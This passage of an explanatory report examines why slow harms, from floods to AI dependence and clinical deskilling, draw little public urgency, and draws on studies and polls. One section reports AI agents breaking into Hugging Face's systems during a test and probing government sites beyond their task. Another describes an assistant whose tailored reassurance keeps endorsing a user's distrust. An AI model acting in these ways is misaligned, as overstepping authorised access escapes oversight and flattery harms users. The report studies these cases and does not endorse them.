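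Stopping after one step is a small error in this example, because it leaves the household only 1 a year worse off than taking two. The error would be larger if the first step were a poor one. Suppose the household starts by spending 1 on sandbags that remove only a tenth of the expected loss. Its total is 19 if it stops there, but 13.5 if it goes on to take two of the better steps at 4 each. The single-action bias would therefore do most harm to people who feel relieved after doing something cheap and ineffective.

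Taking one protective step can also make another less valuable. Drought insurance is worth less to a farmer who already irrigates, because he has less to lose in a dry year. Other measures work better together. A pump is of limited use in a flooded house if water keeps coming back up the drains, so a household that buys one has more reason to fit valves that prevent this. People who choose sensibly will therefore stop early when measures overlap and continue when they work better together.

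As a gradual hazard grows, a decision that was right at first can become wrong. If the household's expected loss slowly doubles to 40, a second step that costs 6 will save 10 a year and be worth taking. But to take it, the household has to reconsider a problem it thinks it has already dealt with.

### Flood-proofing a house

In *One and done?*, Noll, Filatova and Need (2022) examined whether people who have taken one protective step plan to take others. In March and April 2020, they surveyed 4,688 households in flood-prone coastal areas of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands. They asked about eight structural changes to the home, including stronger foundations, water-resistant walls and a refuge or opening in the roof. For each change, they estimated how the number of measures a household had already taken affected its intention to make that change.

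In the full analysis, each past measure multiplied the odds of intending another by between 1.3 and 2.0, depending on the measure. This appears to contradict Weber, but part of the increase may come from comparing households that intended the same number of other measures. Besides the measure in question, a household that has taken none of the eight has seven left that it might intend, while one that has taken four has only three. If each intends three of these, the second household intends all the others it has left, so it is very likely to intend the measure in question too.

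When the researchers left out the number of other intended measures, the effect of past measures was generally small and statistically significant for only five of the eight changes. This is still evidence against a strong tendency to stop after one structural change. It is weaker evidence that one change encourages another, because a house close to the water may need several.

The analysis also compared households with the same level of worry. Weber proposed that a first step discourages a second by reducing worry, so this comparison would hide much of that effect. Noll and colleagues found that more worried households intended to take more measures (r = 0.33). But they surveyed each household only once, so they could not tell whether past work on the house had made people less worried.

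They also measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out. *Exploring the Intention–Behavior Relationship in Flood Adaptation Using Longitudinal Data* surveyed 401 people in Central Vietnam twice and found a substantial gap between the flood measures they intended to take and those they took. People with the strongest intentions were more likely to retrofit their homes, but strength of intention made no apparent difference to whether they prepared emergency devices. A household that has taken one measure could therefore intend to take a second and never do so.

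### Whether adapting weakens support for prevention

In psychology, behavioural spillover is the effect of one action on later, related actions. Climate researchers who study it often ask whether adaptation, which reduces the damage from a warmer climate, makes people less willing to support mitigation, which limits the warming itself. Adaptation could weaken that support by relieving worry, or strengthen it by reminding people of the danger.

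Experiments have mostly found either no change or an increase in support. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) describes several. In one, people who answered questions about sea-level rise and local adaptation became more willing to take part in mitigation. In another, people who read mock newspaper articles about a policy to help farmers adapt became more supportive of both adaptation and mitigation policies. Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries and found that thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to mitigation in two of them.

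Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers in early 2023. Some watched a video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version presented cover crops as adaptation and another as mitigation, while a control group saw no video. The farmers then rated their support for a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions, and 369 gave complete answers. Farmers who saw the adaptation video supported the agreement more than the control group did. The mitigation video had no significant effect.

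The researchers also checked who applied for a cover-crop subsidy later that year, which is better evidence of behaviour than a stated intention. Neither video affected whether people applied.

These experiments show that people can hear about one remedy without losing interest in others. They do not test the single-action bias directly, because nobody had to take a first step. A farmer who has just learned about cover crops still has to plant them, and may feel more worried than before. The relief that Weber described would come only after the farmer had planted them.

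People sometimes choose to protect themselves instead of reducing the danger for everyone. In an experiment with 7,504 people in 34 countries, participants with more resources were more likely to choose local protection over shared emission cuts, according to the news report *Wealthy Nations Risk a ‘Private Solution Trap’ on Climate Action*. This preference could be a serious obstacle to climate policy, but people can have it from the start, without an earlier protective step having relieved their worry.

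### Relief and moral licence

People may also do less after a good deed because they feel it entitles them to behave less well, an effect called moral licensing. Someone who has cycled to work all week may feel free to take a flight at the weekend. The result looks like the single-action bias, but the cyclist feels they have done their share, whereas Weber's farmer feels safer.

Many protective steps do little to make people feel virtuous. Buying crop insurance is prudent, but few farmers would think it entitled them to behave selfishly. Giving money to flood victims in another country may make a donor feel virtuous without making their own house seem safer. Worry relief should mainly reduce further action against the same danger, while moral licensing could also reduce unrelated good deeds, such as volunteering.

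The two explanations also differ when someone else takes the first step. If the council builds a flood wall, residents may worry less and put off buying a pump, but they have done nothing that could give them a moral licence. In research on risk compensation, people with partial protection sometimes behave less cautiously. The residents may have good reason to do so, because the wall has reduced their risk. Their delay counts as single-action bias only if they reduce their effort by more than the fall in danger justifies.

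### An experiment that would isolate the effect

People who choose to take a first step differ from those who do not, so researchers would have to assign that step at random to test whether it stops people taking more. They would also have to measure worry and make sure a second step was still worth taking. They could do this in a game in which each player loses 100 points if there is a flood and can exchange any remaining points for money at the end.

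One group would start with a 10% chance of a flood. A second group would start with a 20% chance and build a barrier that halved it, and the experimenter would refund the cost. A third would also start at 20%, but the experimenter would build the barrier for them. Every player would then have the same number of points and a 10% chance of a flood. Finally, everyone could buy protection that cut the chance to 5%. This would cost 2 points and save 5 on average, so most players would have good reason to buy it.

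If acting relieves worry and makes people stop, players who built the barrier themselves should buy the further step less often than the other two groups. If both they and the players whose barrier the experimenter built bought it less often than those who began at 10%, the drop from 20% would be a better explanation, since 10% might seem safe by comparison. The researchers would need nearly 400 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in purchases from 50% to 40%.

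The researchers would ask only half the players how worried they were before and after the barrier went up, because the question could bring the worry back. Just before offering the further step, they could also repeat the odds to everyone and show some players in every group a vivid picture of a flooded house. If barrier builders buy less further protection because their worry has faded, the picture should increase their purchases more than the other groups'.

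A longer version could test what happens when the danger grows. After players had built their barriers, the chance of a flood would rise from 10% back to 20%, either all at once or by one percentage point in each of ten rounds. Players would see the current odds every round and could buy the further step in any round. If small increases don't revive worry, players in the gradual version should be less likely to have bought that step by the time the chance reaches 20% than players who have just seen it jump to 20%.

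## How slowly accumulating AI harms escape notice

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from weather, floods, farming and gambling. The mechanisms can explain people's calm about AI only if some of its harms also build up in steps too small to notice. Several researchers argue that this could happen to individual users and to whole societies. Their arguments are largely theoretical, but a study of Polish doctors provides figures for a possible case.

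### Harms that depend on a history of use

Checking an AI assistant's answers one at a time works well for finding dangerous instructions or abuse, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that it can miss harms that depend on a history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". In their view, people underestimate such harms because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

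Suppose someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation and tailors its reassurance more and more closely to the user. A reviewer could approve every answer while the user finds it increasingly hard to consider another interpretation. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants generally behave this way.

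The harm in such a case depends on how the assistant's answers combine, as well as on each small failure. An assistant can more easily persuade a user to share personal information once the user trusts it, and details disclosed for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. A later answer can also correct an earlier mistake. Whether a set of answers is harmful can therefore depend on their order.

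Li and colleagues give three reasons why these harms are hard to see. The first is their low salience. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but when someone gradually becomes less willing to consider other views, there is no such record.

Gradual harms are also hard to attribute to AI. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. In a four-week study, Fang and colleagues assigned people different kinds of chatbot and conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, but because the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, the study could not show that extra use was responsible.

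The last obstacle is measurement. Researchers who test single answers usually know what to look for, but those who follow people for months have to decide which outcome matters, what to compare it with and how long to wait. An average may also hide a group that is doing badly. Even a very large study can miss how a user changes over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, but privacy restrictions forced them to judge each conversation separately and prevented them from following a user from one to the next.

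Li and colleagues also caution that repeated use need not be harmful. Repetition can help people learn, and studies of AI companions have found that people felt less lonely for a while after using them. Research on social media found that use was associated with better well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Anyone who claims that long use is harmful therefore has to name the harm and show that use contributes to it. Difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that it exists, because people can't tell a hidden harm from no harm without measuring.

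The paper makes a good case that slow harms are hard to detect. It gives less support to the claim that safety work neglects them, because it does not count how many tests, researchers or grants go to each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments also give little reason to think that stories of catastrophe make readers dismiss AI's present harms. A company might test only single answers because such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, whatever its staff worry about, so trajectory neglect can arise without any of the emotional mechanisms Weber described.

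### Losing influence without a decisive event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger harm of this type in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. The scenario resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative route but does not need a final triggering event.

Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that both need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, so workers have money to spend and companies have reason to supply what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate citizens and keep their cooperation. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens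 and can more easily ignore them.

If AI does more of this work, companies and governments will need people less. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision could lose business to a faster competitor, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind a rival that does not. People would also lose some of the influence they exert deliberately. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

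Trying to solve the problem in one place could make it worse in another. If people lose their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would lose some of their political leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might not recognise what was happening. The economy could grow quickly, and people could become richer while their share of influence shrank. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who judged the danger by their pay would be reassured for years and have little time to respond once wages fell.

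People would also have nothing to compare the change with, since nobody has lived in an economy that does not need human work. This problem differs from a shifting baseline, where people have forgotten the past, because the useful comparison would be with a future nobody has seen.

It is less clear that the process would pass unnoticed. Losing a job is sudden and painful, and mass unemployment would be obvious. The paper's answer to this objection is mostly that people might be unable to stop the change, because companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But people might notice unemployment and still miss their loss of political influence. Someone who loses a job to AI may worry about the rent without connecting the job loss to the government's declining need for taxpayers.

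*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed people, much of the feared loss might never happen. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could show whether gradual disempowerment is under way, such as AI's share of national income and of major corporate decisions. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge how well a whole society serves its people without an outside standard. For now, gradual disempowerment is a projection from plausible incentives, not an observed trend.

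### Finding fewer adenomas without AI

A smaller and better measured example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

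Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had become used to AI help performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

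| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

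Now take a doctor whose true detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, and who compares 100 examinations before the change with 100 after. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examinations. For this doctor it is

√[(0.284 × 0.716)/100 + (0.224 × 0.776)/100] = 0.061,

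or 6.1 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 12 points. The doctor's own figures could therefore easily show anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6. There is nearly a one in five chance that they would show no fall at all, and only about a one in six chance that they would show a statistically significant one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, the doctor would need about 820 examinations in each period.

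The doctors in the study had far fewer, averaging about 42 unaided examinations each before the change and 34 after it, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points. Even if every doctor's true rate had fallen by six points, about a quarter of them would have recorded a rise by chance, and four doctors did record a rise.

Combining all the examinations cancelled out much of this chance variation. With 795 examinations before and 648 after, the margin of error shrinks to about 4.5 points, less than the six-point fall. The pooled data therefore show the decline, even though few doctors could have found it in their own data. Averaging ten winters reveals a warming trend for the same reason.

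Doctors relying on memory would do worse than this calculation suggests, because they do not keep a running count. A fall of six percentage points means that doctors find an adenoma in one fewer of every 17 examinations. When a doctor overlooks an adenoma, the examination looks like one in a healthy patient, so a decline in skill would feel like a run of healthier patients. Any cancer that follows will appear much later.

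The pooled comparison was also possible only because the centres regularly switched the software off. A hospital that always left it on would have no unaided examinations in which to detect a loss of unaided skill.

### Whether AI caused the decline

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed during the winter could have lowered the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

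The patients also changed. A larger share were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they did not know why more than a third of patients had come for the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation for the change in the detection rate.

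The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before AI arrived, although earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked helpful in those trials partly because doctors had become worse without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. The difference between the later rates with and without AI is small enough to be due to chance, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

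Much of the decline came from a few doctors. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers noted that rates also fell most at centres where they had started high. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression could exaggerate the differences between centres or doctors, but it does not readily explain why the overall rate fell.

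It is also uncertain how much the decline mattered to patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. But these adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a substantial change.

Even a real decline could reflect a change in what doctors pay attention to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, called this "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials.

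A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

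This does not rule out the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, doctors may search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once they stop using it.

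The Norwegian figures also show how much individual rates vary. Among doctors with about 100 examinations in both unaided periods, one improved from 35.8% to 44.6% and another declined from 46.2% to 37.2%. Both changes are within the range of chance, but each doctor might have drawn a confident conclusion about AI from their own results.

Other studies also give evidence against a general decline. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors performed 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates did not change significantly. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial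 endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but it included only six doctors.

Many trials cannot show whether doctors' unaided skill declines, because they tested doctors only while the software was on. None of the randomised trials reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* tested the doctors later without it. Li and colleagues describe this measurement problem. The Polish study is best read as a warning that unaided skill might decline, and later evidence is mostly against a lasting loss. Its figures still show that individual doctors would be unlikely to notice a decline of the size it reported.

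### What the mechanisms predict for AI

If people respond to AI as Weber thought they respond to other gradual hazards, their experience of using it should affect their worry in three ways. None of the studies above tested these predictions, though other researchers may have.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless daily use | People worry less as they use AI without recognising any harm, and warnings have less effect on long-standing users | Untested |
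| A moving sense of normal reliance | People notice how fast their reliance on AI is growing more than how large it has become | Untested |
| Relief after one visible safeguard | People who adopt one safeguard worry less and neglect others that are still worthwhile | Untested |

Some evidence suggests that most daily AI use seems harmless. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 and the same for everyone, 69% of people who had one conversation a day would go a year without encountering this problem (0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69). But the problems were more common in conversations about relationships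 and lifestyle, so some people would encounter them much more often.

Even a frightening conversation might not worry a daily user for long. Under the updating rule used earlier for the flooded household, 99% of the alarm would disappear after 21 uneventful conversations, or three weeks at one a day. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were frightening, the next one would come nearly three years later on average.

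Users may also fail to recognise a harmful conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems. Someone who enjoys hearing that their suspicions are correct will remember the conversation fondly and may become more trusting. However, these ratings don't measure worry. To test the prediction, researchers could give randomly chosen people regular access to an assistant for several months, then compare how they and people without access respond to the same warning.

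The moving baseline from the study of weather tweets can illustrate the prediction about reliance. Suppose the share of a person's work that depends on AI rises steadily from 0% to 50% over ten years and then stays there. If the person compares it with the average from two to eight years earlier, it will seem 25 percentage points above normal at the end of the rise. Eight years later it will seem normal, although half of the work still depends on AI. People may remember their working habits better than old winters, so the delay could be much longer. New employees who have always worked with AI would have no earlier baseline to compare with.

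A similar shift could affect research. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the period before AI. If doctors really had lost skill, a researcher who made only the first comparison would mistake part of that loss for a benefit of the software.

Growing reliance on AI is not necessarily a loss. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. A good test would therefore have to measure what people can still do without AI as well as how normal their reliance feels. It could ask the same people every year how much they depend on AI, compare their answers with records of their use, and check whether they stop mentioning their dependence even though it remains high.

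The prediction about safeguards has the least support, because there is little evidence for the single-action bias. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, schedule regular practice with the software off, and use displays that show how uncertain the software's output is. Managers who introduce the practice sessions might feel that they have dealt with the problem and never check whether unaided detection has improved. They might also skip the measurements because they cost too much, so finding hospitals with only one safeguard would not show that relief kept managers from adding the others. Testing this would require random assignment, as in the flood game.

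Stopping early could be especially harmful when one safeguard creates a need for another, as a government income would in Kulveit's example. The payments might make the problem seem solved just when people had more reason to strengthen their control over the government.

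## How much urgency people feel about slow AI harms

Those predictions assume that people feel little urgency about slow AI harms to begin with. Whether polls support this assumption depends partly on the questions asked. Someone can easily agree that a listed harm is worrying without naming AI unprompted as one of the country's biggest problems, ranking it above other issues, or changing their own behaviour because of it.

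*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and separated attitudes to AI from acceptance, meaning willingness to use it. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about 10% of the papers focused on trust. The largest group, 99 studies, dealt with AI in general. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust "AI" may be thinking of a chatbot, a driverless car or a film, so the answer is little evidence of whether they worry about gradually losing a skill.

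### Jobs and data centres

AI can arouse strong feelings. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who strongly opposed it.

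Of the two, worry about jobs is closer to worry about a slow harm, because automation can spread through an economy over many years. But a worker loses a job on a particular day, and can picture that day in advance. The figure also covers all kinds of technology, not only AI.

A data centre has an address and a construction date, so residents know what to oppose and when. Their strong feelings fit Weber's view that people respond to what is concrete and near. But they may object mainly to the noise or higher electricity bills, and might oppose a large warehouse just as strongly.

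Neither figure covers dependence on AI, weakened skills or loss of human contact. Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI's immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but the immediate harms included bias and misinformation, and people can think a harm is likely without worrying about it. These surveys therefore don't show how many people are concerned about slow harms, even on the easiest of the four tests.

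### What people name without a list

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 American adults between 1 and 19 July and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People could give more than one answer. Government or poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12% and the cost of living with 11%. Fewer than 0.5%, or about six people at most, gave an answer that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology". The share was 1% in April and below 0.5% in every other month from January.

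AI is not among the leading answers in other countries either. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers 107 countries and areas. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), a median of 23% of adults named the economy, more than double the share who named work, politics or safety, the next most common answers.

These results suggest that few people feel any urgency about AI. But when asked to name problems, people also leave out ones they consider serious. In late April, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether each problem on a list was "a very big problem" (*Appendix*, 2026). The table compares their answers with the problems people named to Gallup earlier that month. The categories match only roughly, since Pew asked about the affordability of healthcare and about illegal immigration, and Gallup's categories are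 broader.

| Problem | Called it a very big problem (Pew) | Named it unprompted (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drugs | 55% | below 0.5% |
| Guns | 49% | below 0.5% |
| Immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

The last column doesn't mean that Americans are calm about medical bills. About half called gun violence a very big problem, yet almost nobody named it. Far fewer people called immigration a very big problem than called healthcare one, but nearly four times as many named immigration, probably because those who cared about it put it first.

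Climate change, the standard example of a gradual hazard, is an even closer comparison. In March 2026, 44% of adults told Gallup that they worried a great deal about it, but fewer than 0.5% named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem. People can therefore report great concern about a hazard while giving it very low priority. But the same is true of gun violence, which is sudden and frightening, so a gap between the two measures does not show that a hazard is too slow to alarm people.

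There is no matching pair of figures for AI, which was not among the 13 problems whose trends Pew published.

### Why a serious worry goes unnamed

The July answers to Gallup add up to 133%, including 3% who had no opinion, so people who answered gave about 1.3 answers each (130/97). If every adult were very worried about AI but thought two other problems mattered more, 100% would express concern when asked about AI directly, but almost no one would mention it when asked to name the most important problem. This would happen even if people had unlimited capacity for worry, because they usually give only one or two answers to that question.

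Some worries about AI may also be counted under other headings. A worker who fears that AI will replace him might simply say "jobs", and someone alarmed by fake videos might say "elections" or "the media". A parent whose children talk to chatbots more than to their friends might complain about the decline of the family. This is especially likely with slow harms, because people can notice a consequence without connecting it to AI. The tiny share for technology is therefore a poor measure of how many people are troubled by something AI contributes to.

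Asking voters how important each issue is avoids the limit on answers. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. Healthcare made the top three although only 4% had named it in July. AI did not, but the top three alone can't show whether it would have come fourth or last.

It is thus fairly well established that people give AI low priority, at least when they answer without a list of issues to choose from. It is less clear whether they are strongly concerned about its slow harms. Many people may worry about growing dependent on AI but have more pressing problems, or most may hardly have thought about it. This matters to anyone who wants to raise the alarm, because a reminder can revive only a worry that people already have.

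### Comparing users with non-users

If harmless daily use makes people calmer, frequent users of AI should worry less than people who never use it. Gallup broke down its July answers by sex, race, age, education, party and income, but not by AI use, and too few answers mentioned technology for a breakdown by AI use to be meaningful.

Even a large difference would be weak evidence for the prediction. Imagine 100 people who have never used an AI assistant, half of them calm about AI and half worried. If 70% of the calm people and 30% of the worried ones become regular users, there will be 35 calm and 15 worried users, and 15 calm and 35 worried non-users. A survey would find that 70% of users were calm, compared with 30% of non-users, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

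People who have bad experiences with their assistants may also stop using them. If 5 of the 15 worried users stop, 35 of the remaining 45 users are calm, or 78%. The share of non-users who are calm falls to 27%, because non-users now include the 5 who stopped. The survey would show an even bigger difference between users and non-users because harmful experiences had led some people to quit.

Usefulness could have a similar effect. According to Slovic's account of the affect heuristic, someone who likes an assistant because it saves an hour a day will tend to judge it less risky, whether or not it has ever done any harm. People whose jobs involve a lot of AI might instead see more risk, since they may have the most reason to fear that it will replace them. Randomly assigning access would remove the bias from people choosing whether to use AI, but not the effect of usefulness.

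### Users who do feel urgency

Some people are worried enough about their dependence on chatbots to try to stop. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied posts from 2023 to 2025 on two Reddit forums: r/AIDangers, where people mostly discuss broad threats from AI, and r/ChatbotAddiction, where they discuss compulsive use and recovery. The researchers used language models to help assign each post one of 14 themes.

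The paper describes a collection of 2,428 posts, but its counts by theme add up to 1,185. Of those 1,185 posts, 457 (38.6%) were about dependence, recovery, coping or damage to mental health, and 225 of the 457 were mainly about recovery, support or ways of coping. People who go to a forum about chatbot addiction are hardly typical users, so these figures cannot show how common the problem is or what share of the public has cut back. They do show that a gradual harm can lead people to act.

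In several of these accounts, a sudden event made users notice a dependence that had been growing for months, much as switching off the software in the Polish hospitals let researchers measure doctors' unaided skill. One user had depended on AI for about a year before a chatbot's reply caused intense guilt and shame, which they described as a possible turning point. Others felt hurt or manipulated when a software update changed the behaviour of a chatbot they had become attached to. One user reported almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. But people tend to write about events, so a user who slowly became dependent and slowly stopped would have less to tell and might never post.

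Zhu and colleagues also had a program score the emotions in each post. Sadness and disgust were highest in posts about dependence and recovery, while fear was higher in posts about losing control to AI and about technical risks. This is roughly what Weber would expect, since slow harm seemed to frighten even the people suffering from it less than the thought of catastrophe did. But the program scored only the wording, and people who write about AI taking control use words such as "extinction" and "threat", which may raise the fear score. The posts about dependence and recovery also contained some fear. One, about long dependence and a change to the platform, scored 0.162 for fear, 0.223 for disgust and 0.064 for sadness.

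Another user described being "genuinely terrified" after hearing experts discuss the dangers of AI. This person had apparently not been harmed by AI, so description alone was enough to cause fear. Some of the people who had been dependent on chatbots wrote with more shame or sorrow than fear, yet still gave them up. If their posts accurately reflect their feelings, emotions other than fear may also lead people to protect themselves.

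### The break-ins of summer 2026

Much more sudden AI harms occurred in the summer of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI had halted training after further incidents.

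A break-in has a date, a victim and a culprit. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack within two months, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). A slight decline over a year in people's ability to write without help seems unlikely to prompt a similar inquiry. But the reaction of a company or a senator does not measure public worry. OpenAI had practical reasons to stop agents that were escaping its control, regardless of how anyone felt about them.

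The July poll gives a good picture of public opinion before the news spread. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Gallup had finished interviewing the day before, so the near-absence of technology from that month's answers is weak evidence of how people reacted to the break-ins.

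Later polls with the same question could reveal a large reaction but not a small one. If the true share of people who named technology doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the margin of error on the change between two polls of 1,200 people would be about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point change. The figure had also already reached 1% in April, so a rise to that level would not be unusual.

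Answers to the question do change after sudden events that are big enough. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in February. The share rose to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 5% in May, 4% in June and 3% in July. Mentions of fuel prices also rose, from below 0.5% in February to 4% in May and June. Mentions of the war may have declined because the fighting changed, because of other news or because people got used to the war, but the percentages don't show which.

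None of these surveys measured concern about slow AI harms both before and after the break-ins, so it is unknown whether the attacks drew attention away from problems such as dependence, made people more worried about AI of every kind, or had no effect. To find out, researchers would need to have asked the same people about a sudden harm and a slow one before July and ask them again now. They should also let people say what worries them about AI before showing them any list.

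### Where experts rank overreliance

It would be easier to call public calm about slow AI harms a mistake if specialists agreed that these were the most serious dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

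The experts considered 24 risks. For each one on which they claimed expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. All the experts could also choose the three risks that concerned them most over the same period.

One of the 24 risks was "overreliance and unsafe use". It covers emotional or practical dependence on AI, weaker social ties, and trusting AI when that is dangerous, as in a medical emergency. Overreliance came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

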